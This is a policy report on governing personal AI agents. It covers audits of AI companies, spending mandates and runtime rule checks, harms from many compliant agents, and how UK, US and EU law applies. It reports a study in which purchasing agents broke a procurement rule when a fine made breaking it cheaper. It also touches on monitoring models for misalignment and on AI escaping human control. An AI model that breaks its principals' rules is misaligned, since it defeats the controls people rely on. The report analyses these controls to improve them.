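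Outside checks can lead to corrections. In October, METR reported weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

More access would not solve every problem. Cotra argues that companies don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI would try to escape human control. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before a company continues a major training run. For now, it treats as an aspiration the full "safety case", a complete argument from evidence like those used in aviation.

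### Evidence about users' decisions

A company could be careful about biological weapons and still build a shopping agent that steers its users. METR's reviews of Anthropic don't test for such steering. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined agents the companies used internally, not those they sold to the public.

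The scored reviews come only slightly closer to assessing AI's effects on users. None of Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators covers whether a product manipulates people or makes them dependent on it. One is whether companies support efforts to help citizens understand what AI can and can't do, and no company met it. The *AI Safety Index* grades companies on "current harms", with a best grade of B-, but the main finding it reports under that heading is about military use. The AI Agent Index surveys what developers disclose about their agents, not how those agents affect users.

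The best evidence on users is still the study by Sharma and colleagues, which relied on one company's data. Other companies presumably hold similar records, but their own rules don't require them to look for the same effects or publish what they find.

Some tests need no permission, such as the one Allouah and colleagues ran in their mock shop. Researchers could repeat it after every update and publish how often the agent's choice changed. But they couldn't learn whether real customers regretted their purchases, because only the company and the shop have those records.

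### What self-governance lacks

Outside verification currently depends on the consent of the company under review. Anthropic chose to give METR access and could limit what METR published. A company with more to hide could refuse, and the public would learn nothing about its models from METR. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, shows how hard it is for a company to create its own independent judge. Wong notes that the board is legally separate from Meta but depends on Meta's money.

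Voluntary promises also carry no penalty when a company breaks them. The White House set up no system to monitor the commitments companies made to it or to punish breaches. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it or face fines, but it lets them decide much of what the framework contains. Companies may respond by promising less. Calvin criticised Anthropic for writing a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei defended this too as necessary for flexibility.

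Self-governance does not bind companies that promise nothing. The *AI Safety Index* recommends that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral publish full safety frameworks, so four of the nine companies it graded lacked one. Anyone can download some of these companies' models and build an agent with them. A bank that did so could write its own rules for the agent, but it would have no safety framework to hold the developer to.

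The people affected have no formal say in these rules. Wong argues that industry rules can shape later law without democratic debate, especially when legislators depend on companies for expertise, and companies also help write the technical standards that make laws specific. An unhappy customer can at least switch to another agent, but the saver's spouse, who shares the account and never agreed to the agent's terms, can't.

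## Technical controls on what agents may do

A company's promise that its agent will ask before moving money protects the saver only if something makes the agent ask. Developers can train the agent to ask, and they can also build controls outside it, such as a payment system that rejects any transfer the saver didn't authorise. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call such outside systems "agent infrastructure". They compare this infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, and training to driving lessons.

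### Why instructions aren't enough

The simplest control is a rule in the agent's instructions. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how well this works by having twelve models act as a purchasing assistant at a simulated company. Each model had to choose one of five suppliers for a toner order, and its instructions mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the required certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800.

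Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. Seven complied less often when the instructions also mentioned a $2,400 fine and a small chance of an audit. The researchers attribute this to the fine turning a prohibition into a price. The table shows how often four of the models complied.

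| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral statement, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

The researchers had told the models to watch costs, and ten of the twelve were open-weight, so the strongest agents may do better. But pressure from managers and employees also caused many violations. A company using one of these models could not assume the model would follow a rule just because it was in the instructions.

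Controls outside the model don't depend on whether the model obeys. There are six main kinds.

| Control | What goes in | What it checks | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending mandate | The user's signed limits and a proposed payment | Whether the payment is within the limits | Payment or rejection | A bad choice can be within the limits |
| Rules checked before an action | Any proposed action | Whether a rule permits it | Permission or refusal | Wrong labels, and actions that bypass the check |
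| Confirmation for risky steps | A proposed action and its risk | Whether a person needs to decide | A request to the user or automatic approval | The user may approve a bad action |
| Delay and undo | A pending or finished action | Whether someone can still cancel or reverse it | Cancellation, reversal or completion | Some actions are permanent |
| Identifier | The agent's credentials | Whether they are genuine and who answers for the agent | A link to a person or firm | An identified agent can still do harm |
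| Activity log | Actions and decisions | Nothing at the time | A record for later review | Gaps, or nobody reads it |

### Permissions and spending mandates

An agent that signs in with its user's password can do everything the user can. According to Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, companies must currently either allow such full access or block the agent. The protocol, which Meta and the AI company Sierra announced in October 2026, adds levels of access in between. A hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the user signs in, and require the user's approval for a booking.

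The access levels that users can choose are still coarse. The protocol's first draft offered only read-only or write access, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) from the independent tracker poppy.md. A savings agent with write access might be able to cancel standing orders as well as move money, unless the bank set further limits.

A spending mandate is more precise. It is a signed digital document in which the user authorises an agent to make payments within stated limits. Google announced the best-documented version, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and has since passed the work to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group, PPC Land reports.

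AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describe how an agent can buy something while the user is away:

1. The user gives the agent a task, and the agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants.
2. The agent drafts an "open" mandate with the limits. A screen that no language model controls shows it to the user, who approves it, for example with a fingerprint.
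3. The agent chooses a product, and the merchant signs the final order.
4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that exact order and payment.
5. The merchant checks the order against the user's limits, and the payment companies check the payment. Both must use ordinary software for this, not a language model.
6. If a check fails, the agent receives a rejection with the reason. Otherwise the payment goes through and the parties get signed receipts.

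AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes limits on the size of a payment, the permitted payees, the dates, how often the agent may pay and its total budget. The total matters because limits for each payee add up. An agent that may pay £100 to each of nine shops can spend £900, and adding a tenth raises that to £1,000 without changing any shop's limit. The payments company Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before a customer can add a payee.

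Small ambiguities could defeat these checks. AP2 defines the payment limit in cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. A company that confused the two would apply a limit 100 times too high or too low.

A more basic weakness is that the agent drafts the limits itself. If it has interpreted "better" as "pays the highest rate", the user has to notice this on the approval screen. AP2 lets one company fill several or all of the roles, so the company behind the agent may also supply that screen and would then be checking its own agent.

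### Rules checked before each action

Agents also delete files, send messages and read private data, which payment mandates don't cover. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that can check any action against machine-readable rules. It intercepts the action and reduces it to three facts: the actor, the operation and its target. A rule engine then permits or prohibits the action without involving the language model. If no rule applies or the check breaks down, the engine refuses the action.

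A rule can cover a whole category. A ban on fixed-term accounts would include a "two-year bond", provided someone had recorded such bonds as a type of fixed-term account. A rule can also attach duties to a permission. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent may install software only if it accepts a duty to notify the head of security by a deadline, and the system raises an alarm if the agent misses it.

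Each check took less than 10 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to leave actions unchecked. However, Joshi and colleagues measured this on a single machine and did not measure how many harmful actions the rules stopped. Their prototype also only simulates checking credentials. They warn that companies can weaken controls by relaxing one confirmation requirement after another, until an agent has more power than anyone decided to give it.

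### A mandate for the savings agent

Suppose the saver wants to keep £1,000 in the old account and needs the other £19,000 in the spring. The table's second column is a sample mandate, and the last two columns show what happens when the agent proposes two different accounts.

| Condition | The saver's mandate | Easy-access account paying 4% | Two-year account paying 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | No more than £19,000 in total | Passes | Passes |
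| Payee | One of five named banks | Passes | Passes |
| Account type | Easy access only, with no notice period or withdrawal charge | Passes | Fails |
| Date | Within the next 14 days | Passes | Passes |
| Confirmation | Ask before opening an account or moving more than £500 | Saver approves | Not requested |
| Result | | **Permitted** | **Blocked** |

For the easy-access account, the software checks the first four conditions and finds that the transfer needs confirmation. The saver's bank then shows the new bank's name, the amount, the interest rate and the withdrawal terms. The saver approves, the agent opens the account, and the bank sends the money and records the transfer.

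The two-year account pays more, but the software rejects it because of its type, sends the agent the reason and logs the attempt. The saver never receives an approval request, so they can't approve the account by mistake. Firm limits like this also worked in Yan's experiment.

AP2 has standard fields for the amount, payee and date. The account type would need a new kind of limit, which the protocol allows if someone defines its format and how to check it. To require confirmation, the saver could use AP2's other mode, in which the user approves the final transaction. The first version of AP2 was built around card payments, with bank transfers planned for later, so a saver might not be able to use this mandate today.

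Even a working mandate would rely on accurate labels. A bank might describe an account as "easy access" even if it allowed only two withdrawals a year. The mandate also wouldn't show whether 4% is a good rate, and an agent that looked at only one of the five banks would pass every check.

### Confirmation, delay and undo

The £500 threshold in the sample mandate limits confirmation to risky steps. Other simple triggers are a new payee or an irreversible action. A company can also have a model estimate the risk, which may catch unusual cases but adds another system that can be wrong. Asking less often should reduce approval fatigue, although participants in Yan's experiment were no better at blocking oversteps when a model filtered the requests.

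Under AP2, a merchant that is unsure what the user wants can also require the user to return and confirm, and a bank can demand extra authentication. But Chan and colleagues think AI companies could hesitate to let users limit profitable activities such as purchases. They point out that social media companies haven't offered detailed feed controls, some of which would reduce advertising revenue.

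A delay gives the user time to cancel. If the new account pays three percentage points more than the old one, holding the £19,000 transfer for a day costs the saver about £1.56 in interest. That is a small price for a chance to catch a mistake, but the saver can catch it only by learning about the pending transfer and checking it. When an agent is buying concert tickets, a day's delay could mean losing the seats.

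Undo functions help after an agent has acted. For example, software can return to a saved state, and banks can void fraudulent payments. Chan and colleagues expect some merchants to resist undo functions for agents' orders because frequent cancellations would make demand hard to predict. Easy reversal could also make developers and users less careful, so they suggest making people pay part of the cost through insurance. Their paper sets out ideas for research and does not measure how much harm undo functions would prevent. In the savings example, the saver could move the money back, but the bank might have stopped offering the old account by then.

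### Identifiers and logs

To tie an agent to a responsible person or firm, someone has to verify that party's identity and then link it to the agent. Chan and colleagues also propose an identifier for each "instance" of an agent, the copy that works for one user. A bank could then block one faulty agent without blocking every customer who uses the same model. If an agent split a task among several helpers, the identifier could connect them to the original agent.

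AI Frontiers argues that identification rules should be stricter for more consequential actions, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Chan calls enforcement an open question in the talk *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*. One option he raises is for websites to use anti-bot software to turn away any agent without a valid identifier.

Payment companies have built separate systems. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026, and the payments company Ant International followed in April, according to Forkast. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three are now trying to make their systems work together.

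A bank that knows whose agent it is dealing with still has to check whether the customer authorised a transfer. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) explains that Visa's protocol proves who an agent is, while the Personal Agent Protocol covers whether the customer has let it act on an account.

Logs let people investigate an agent's actions afterwards. The prototype by Joshi and colleagues records which rule decided each case and which version of the rules was in force. AP2's mandates and receipts can show what the user authorised and what the merchant agreed to sell, but the protocol doesn't specify how long to keep them or how to settle disputes.

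Card companies don't routinely share what a customer authorised an agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the technical body behind chip cards, has released a draft framework for sharing this information and is seeking comments on it.

These records would help with a dispute over an unauthorised payment, but less with one over a poor choice. They could show that the saver approved an account paying 4%, but not that the agent had discarded a similar one paying 4.5%. The log would reveal that only if it included the rejected accounts and the reason for rejecting each. More generally, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature.

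### The cost to privacy

A log detailed enough to explain a savings decision would reveal the saver's balance and plans to buy a house. If the log leaked along with an identifier, criminals could use it to choose targets. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. A trusted intermediary could reduce these risks by holding the identity and disclosing it only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations, but someone would still have to decide what those conditions are.

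Designers can also limit what each party sees. AP2 sends the order mandate to the merchant and the payment mandate to the payment companies, and the agent reveals only the limits that each check needs. This protects buyers, because a merchant that knew a customer's maximum price could charge it. Alavi and Nozari showed how much a seller can infer from conversation alone. But AP2 also allows a merchant to process its own payments, which could weaken the separation between the two mandates.

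Collecting less data makes investigations harder. The log by Joshi and colleagues records the names of data fields but not their contents, so it could show that a decision used the account balance without revealing the amount. The researchers acknowledge that fully reproducing a decision would require logging more.

### Design that protects judgment

Savers can't object when an agent rejects an account they never see. Agents could list the best options they rejected, with a reason for each, such as "5% interest, but you couldn't withdraw for two years". They could also disclose any commission.

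What an agent displays can affect people's decisions, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved far fewer unsafe requests when they saw more of the facts. Disclosure protects people less when an agent actively persuades them, as the experiment with a chatbot that promoted sponsored products showed. An agent that ignored commission when ranking accounts would protect people better than one that only disclosed it. Neither experiment tested whether people choose better when they see rejected options.

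An agent can prevent some mistakes by asking for the user's priorities before it searches. In the savings example, "When will you need this money?" would have been enough. But *Should I State or Should I Show?* found that written instructions often convey a person's preferences no better than past choices do. An agent could use both and ask the user about any conflict, though it would need access to more personal data.

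Agents should also state what they are unsure of. A savings agent might not know whether a rate will last or whether the saver can do without the money for a year. Only the saver can answer the second question, so the agent should ask it before searching. A general warning that AI can make mistakes is unlikely to help much, since Shaw and Nave's participants accepted a lot of wrong advice even when offered a bonus for correct answers.

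Users also need to be able to switch agents, take their preferences with them and cancel the old agent's access. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which limits how long an abandoned agent keeps its authority. Open protocols also make switching easier, because a shop that supports one can deal with any compatible agent. But people with the weaker agent in Project Deal mostly didn't notice their disadvantage, so they would have had little reason to switch. Independent comparisons of agents' results would help users decide whether to switch.

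### Dependence on wide adoption

One user can benefit from an undo function or a confirmation step even if nobody else has it, but identifiers and mandates work only if the other party recognises them. UCP, a shopping protocol from Google and several large retailers, uses AP2 mandates only when both the business and the agent's platform support them. If 60% of businesses and 60% of platforms supported them, and purchases paired the two at random, mandates would cover 36% of purchases.

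Official support can also make a protocol seem to work better in practice than it does. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, cites Sierra's announcement that every Shopify shop automatically publishes a file for the protocol. On 17 November, three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury were still publishing files for version 0.4, which is incompatible with version 1.0, so an agent built only for 1.0 could not have used them. Signed approvals, and payments tied to them, were still planned features.

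A single protocol is unlikely to replace the others. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that merchants will need several, each for a different job. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, calls for open standards that let anyone verify what a person has authorised and the limits they set. His organisation writes such standards and so has an interest in their adoption, but the mismatched versions support his case.

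According to GovAI's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, companies will probably build most of this infrastructure because it makes their products more valuable, but they are less certain to make it secure, compatible and fair to every agent. For example, a large shop could accept its own agent's mandates but make rival agents ask for confirmation each time.

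### Harms from many compliant agents

Every control so far applies to one agent or one action, but agents that each follow their rules can still cause harm together. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) gives an example from lending. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but lenders have less data on one. Each lending agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from its estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness.

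Suppose the agents approve anyone who scores at least 60 after the penalty. An applicant with an estimate of 70 and a long credit history loses 5 points and gets the loan. Another with the same estimate but a short history loses 15 points and is rejected. Each agent passes a check that it treats equal final scores equally, but applicants with short histories get fewer loans.

This example proves less than the paper's title suggests, because a single lending agent would produce the same gap. The fault is in a check that covers final scores but not approval rates. The researchers, who work at the bank Santander, say that their lending simulation isn't a general proof that interaction creates new harms.

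Some of the other failures they list do require several agents. Permissions that are harmless separately can together allow something nobody authorised. For example, if one agent is allowed to read customers' statements and pass summaries to a second, and the second is allowed to email outside partners, private data could leave the bank without either agent breaking a rule.

Their proposed remedy is to monitor the whole group of agents. One measure compares the agents' observed behaviour with the behaviour the bank expects:

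*M*₂ = 1 − *D* / log 2

Here *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. *M*₂ is 1 if the patterns match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap at all. In one simulation the researchers built to test it, this monitoring alerted earlier than a monitor that waited for a prohibited outcome. They have not validated it in a working bank. The measure also depends on the expected pattern, so unfair lending will score well if that is what the bank expects.

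de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues expect group monitoring to work only if all important actions pass through a checkpoint, the harm is measurable, and someone can step in quickly enough. A bank might meet these conditions for its own agents, but it can't see what happens across the market.

Suppose 100,000 AI agents each move a saver's £19,000 out of the same bank on the same afternoon because a competitor has raised its interest rate. Each agent is authorised to make its transfer, but the bank loses £1.9 billion in deposits. Chan and colleagues propose separate digital channels for agents, which would let a bank see how much of the outflow came from them and suspend that traffic in an emergency. Neither would be possible for agents that used the bank's ordinary website. A one-day hold on agents' transfers would also give the bank and its regulator time to respond, but it would delay savers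 who had good reason to leave.

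## How existing law applies to agents

A developer can build an agent that asks permission before moving money, and a bank can hold the agent's transfers for a day. Companies may leave out such controls unless the law holds them responsible for the results. Regulators in the UK and the United States argue that existing law already does, because a company is responsible for its agent much as it is for its staff. Their argument is strong for misleading claims, misuse of personal data and unlicensed financial services, but weaker when an agent makes a bad decision without breaking a specific rule.

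### What regulators have said

On 30 October 2026 the DRCF's four members published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together as more people use these agents. The members are the FCA; the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law; the Information Commission (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and the communications regulator Ofcom. The statement's force depends on the laws each member already enforces. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that a single shopping assistant could concern all four.

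The CMA has given the most detail. According to its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what its agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

That guidance, from March, was for businesses whose agents deal with customers, for example by handling refunds. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November, the CMA (2026) explained that the same law protects people who use their own agent. The supplier must describe the agent accurately, warn users of its limitations and let them easily control what it can do. The supplier's terms must not contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. A company that advertised an agent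 as fit to manage people's savings and then disclaimed all responsibility in the small print would probably break that last requirement.

On the same day, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations of technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that start moving money, arranging loans or making investment decisions. Companies need the FCA's authorisation for many of these activities, and they can't avoid this by calling themselves technology providers, according to Stan (2026) in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*. Some products may not need authorisation at first but come to need it later, as developers add features.

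*FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reports that the duties within authorised firms stay with the business and its senior managers. The FCA also wants agents to have clear limits, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position in September. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson sees no need for new laws yet and wants the FTC to enforce existing ones. Ferguson compares an agent to a tool and thinks companies describe agents as if they were people to avoid blame for what the agents do.

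He was more lenient towards developers before. In 2024 he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the FTC cancelled the order after he became chair. The two positions are compatible, because Rytr's customers would have posted the fake reviews, whereas a company that deploys its own agent is using the tool itself. Personal agents fall in between, because the developer builds and runs the agent but the user tells it what to do.

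The FTC can also enforce some voluntary promises. Zweifel-Keegan expects it to act if leading developers break the safety commitments they made at the White House in autumn 2026.

### The law at each step of the savings example

Suppose a user tells the agent in a UK budgeting app to move £20,000 to a better account. The table shows the main rules that apply at each step.

| Step | Consumer law | Data protection law | Financial rules |
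|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | The app should disclose how much of the market it covers | The agent should use only the data it needs | An app that reads customers' bank accounts needs FCA permission |
| Filtering | Results should match the saver's criteria, with important limitations clearly disclosed | The company should keep traceable logs | The Consumer Duty can apply if an authorised firm provides the agent |
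| Recommending | The app should disclose how it ranks accounts and any links with banks | The company should keep traceable logs | Rules on financial promotions may apply |
| Opening the account | The bank's terms must be fair | The saver may be able to have a person review an automatic refusal | The new bank must follow the Consumer Duty |
| Moving the money | The saver must be able to control easily how far the agent can act | The company must keep payment data secure | A company that starts payments for customers needs authorisation, and banks must usually refund unauthorised payments |

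The consumer law column draws on an example in the CMA's guidance in which a service's agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deal. The data protection column is partly based on PPC Land's report of the ICO's position on logs and data use.

Consumer law would cover some versions of the savings mistake. If the agent recommended a two-year account without mentioning that the saver couldn't withdraw the money, the company would probably have left out information the saver needed. It is harder to say the company broke the law if the agent disclosed the term but had already ruled out every easy-access account. The saver asked for a "better" account, and the one with the highest rate arguably is one.

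Financial rules cover the last step most strictly and the agent's most important choice least strictly. In the UK, advice on investments is a regulated activity, but advice on ordinary savings accounts generally isn't. A company that only filtered and ranked accounts might therefore not need authorisation or be subject to the Consumer Duty, while a bank offering the same agent could be subject to it.

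Refund rules may not help either, because they cover payments that customers didn't authorise, and a saver who signed a mandate has probably authorised any transfer within it, however unwise. US payment rules offer only partial guidance on agents that exceed their authority, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Mills Review calls for consumers to be able to give agents limited authority that they can withdraw, according to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm. It also notes that the UK has no legal definition of an agent's identity.

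### Rules about outcomes and rules about processes

Outcome-based regulation sets the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. The Consumer Duty and much of data protection law work this way. Process-based regulation, such as the EU AI Act, sets the steps a firm must take.

For the savings agent, an outcome rule might require that customers get accounts that suit their needs. A process rule might require the company to test whether the agent favours accounts at the top of the page, and to keep the results. A regulator can check compliance with the process rule just by asking for those results. But the agent could pass the test and still never ask when the saver needs the money, because no test covered that.

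Reed and colleagues argue that regulators can easily check whether a company completed the steps the AI Act requires, but that those steps make AI safer only if lawmakers predicted the right ones. They add that the same requirement may suit credit scoring but make no sense on a social media platform, and that the rules don't cover risks nobody foresaw in 2024.

Outcome rules seem to avoid this problem, because in principle the reason for a failure doesn't matter. For example, an automated system used by the Dutch tax authority marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that staff had poorly understood the model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for the results.

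According to Reed and colleagues, outcome rules are less strict in practice than they appear. Regulators publish guidance and tend to be lenient with firms that follow it. They also mainly ask firms to set up governance systems, which can reduce risk but never remove it. The resulting duty is one of "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but doesn't require firms to guarantee the outcome.

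Some softening is sensible, because a bank that faced a heavy penalty for every isolated mistake might offer no agent at all, leaving savers in poor accounts. But softening also means that applying the same law to agents doesn't guarantee customers a good result. The UK's financial and data regulators also seem to differ on whether an agent's autonomy can excuse a failure. Richard Nevinson of the ICO said in October that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (reported in Neely, *AI agents*, 2026), whereas Reed and colleagues read the Mills Review as leaving the question to future reform.

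### Three assumptions that agents strain

Reed and colleagues argue that current regulation rests on three assumptions: that firms can foresee and control the risks of what they do, that humans make and carry out decisions, and that firms can give reasons for those decisions.

**Foreseeing risks.** The firm with the legal duty may not know about or be able to control a risk that another company created. An agent's behaviour can also drift as it deals with more people and systems. After a failure, a regulator may learn little about whether the same agent would fail again.

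The law can even discourage firms from monitoring their agents closely. Close monitoring creates evidence that a bank knew about a problem, and evidence gathered for one regulator can expose the bank to action by others. The bank can claim ignorance if it barely monitors its agent. Regulators could remove this advantage by treating poor monitoring as a failure in itself. The CMA's guidance partly does this by telling businesses to check their agents regularly and fix problems quickly.

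One objection is that a firm can know an agent will sometimes go wrong without predicting every action. A bank can't predict which employee will make a mistake, but it can still limit how much each may transfer. Reed and colleagues partly agree. They think firms need technical limits on what an agent can do, as well as a policy of reviewing its decisions. If courts agreed, spending mandates and similar controls would become part of complying with the law. A bank that gave its agent unlimited access to customers' money would have difficulty arguing that the resulting loss was unforeseeable.

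Many laws use open standards such as "reasonable care". Judges can apply these standards to human decisions because they can imagine what they would have done in the person's place, but they can't do that with a model.

Other laws define their scope by what people do. The UK's Online Safety Act covers content that users generate or share on a service. Ofcom could therefore investigate whether the platform X had protected people from illegal AI-generated images, but not how the separate Grok service created them. Reed and colleagues expect harder cases, such as when a company tells an agent to promote its business and the agent prompts the platform's own AI to write the posts. It is then unclear whether any user generated them.

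Regulators learn from failures by asking firms to explain them. An agent's explanation may be false, and repeating the same request may not produce the same result. Human explanations can be unreliable too, but a regulator can question an employee, compare the answers with other evidence and hold the employee accountable.

Reed and colleagues would therefore move oversight from reviewing finished decisions to monitoring systems as they run. Reviewers would need immediate access to logs and test results, and perhaps the power to suspend an agent. They think such oversight would require automation. Better logs can show that the savings agent discarded an account because of its interest rate, even if nobody can explain why the model gave the rate so much weight.

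### Reaching the companies behind the agent

If a bank can't control risks that arise in the model, regulators can try to reach the model's developer. Reed and colleagues propose two main ways to do so. Microsoft, which supplies AI to banks, paid for their research, although the proposals would put more duties on companies like it.

Contracts are the less intrusive option. The FCA already requires financial firms that outsource IT services to make sure the supplier discloses developments that could affect its work, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to the data and premises they need. These duties fall on the financial firm, but suppliers that want such firms as customers have written special contract terms to meet them. Regulators could ask firms to obtain similar promises about agents.

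Developers will probably resist, because the main risk is unpredictable behaviour that they can't price. A bank must also know what to ask for. A large bank can negotiate, but a small company with a budgeting app will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms. TheCityUK, which represents the UK financial industry, reports that its members want clearer guidance on how the rules apply to firms that depend on unregulated technology suppliers.

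A more serious gap appears when savers use their own agents. Outsourcing rules cover a bank's suppliers, so they don't cover the developer of a customer's agent. The bank may have no contract with that developer and no way to learn how the agent chooses accounts.

The other route is the UK's critical third parties regime, introduced in 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess itself every year, test how it would cope with disruption, practise managing incidents and undergo an annual review by the regulator. Writing in July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected the Treasury to designate major AI providers by the end of the year.

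This would help if a popular model failed and thousands of agents stopped working at once. It would do little for savers whose agents worked normally but gave poor recommendations, because the regime is meant to prevent disruption. Regulators may also lack the expertise to combine what they learn from many firms. Reed and colleagues suggest the developers might have to do that analysis themselves, which would give supervised companies a large part in defining the risk.

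### Judging an agent against a competent human

Where a law requires reasonable care, Reed and colleagues propose that an agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Courts could then rely on evidence they already use, such as the opinion of other professionals. Similarly, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". For tasks where performance can be measured well, such as reading medical scans, regulators could set a numerical minimum and raise it as the technology improves.

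In the savings example, a competent adviser would ask when the customer needs the money, so an agent that locked it away without asking would clearly fail the test.

In other cases the answer depends on which human the court compares the agent with. Many people leave their savings in poor accounts for years, so almost any working agent would beat the average saver. A trained adviser is a better comparison if the company presents the agent as an expert. But if people can't afford an adviser, the realistic alternative is no advice. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that society might accept a medical system slightly worse than a specialist if it meant much shorter waits.

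Courts would also have to decide whether to judge an agent by a single decision or by its whole record. Suppose human advisers recommend an unsuitable account to 4% of customers, and an agent makes the same mistake with 2%. The agent is better on average, but it may fail the same kind of customer every time, while different advisers make different mistakes. With a million customers, the agent's 20,000 bad recommendations could all go to people who need their money soon. Regulators should therefore compare results for different groups as well as the average.

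### Agents under the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents aren't high-risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by certain EU product laws, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

Assessing whether someone is creditworthy is on the list, but choosing a savings account isn't. The same general-purpose agent could help a person choose an account and help a small lender assess loan applicants. Because the test depends on intended use, it suits a product with one purpose better than an agent that accepts almost any task.

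Some rules still apply to agents outside the high-risk category. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. But the information developers provide is generic. As Reed and colleagues point out, a developer can't be expected to describe how the risks differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

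Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Developers build some oversight measures into the system and identify others for deployers to carry out.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, make sure that input data they control is suitable, monitor the system and keep its logs. They must also suspend use of the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Reed and colleagues treat this last duty as absolute and most of the others as duties of care.

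The Article lets deployers organise their own staff and activities when they carry out the oversight measures. Ignoring the developer's instructions would break the rules, but deployers need not install every measure exactly as specified. This flexibility makes sense because a developer doesn't know how each lender works, but it also means that a safeguard in use may differ from the version the developer tested.

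Neither article sets a minimum for how many mistakes reviewers must catch. In Anthropic's test, people with the power to refuse approved most of the dangerous commands, so a company could appoint trained reviewers and still have little effective oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that these provisions don't suit systems designed to work largely without people. They also doubt that governments have the technical staff to enforce the provisions.

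The Act also leaves a gap for consumers, because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If a consumer gets an agent directly from its developer, there may be no deployer with duties under Article 26, even if the task is high-risk.

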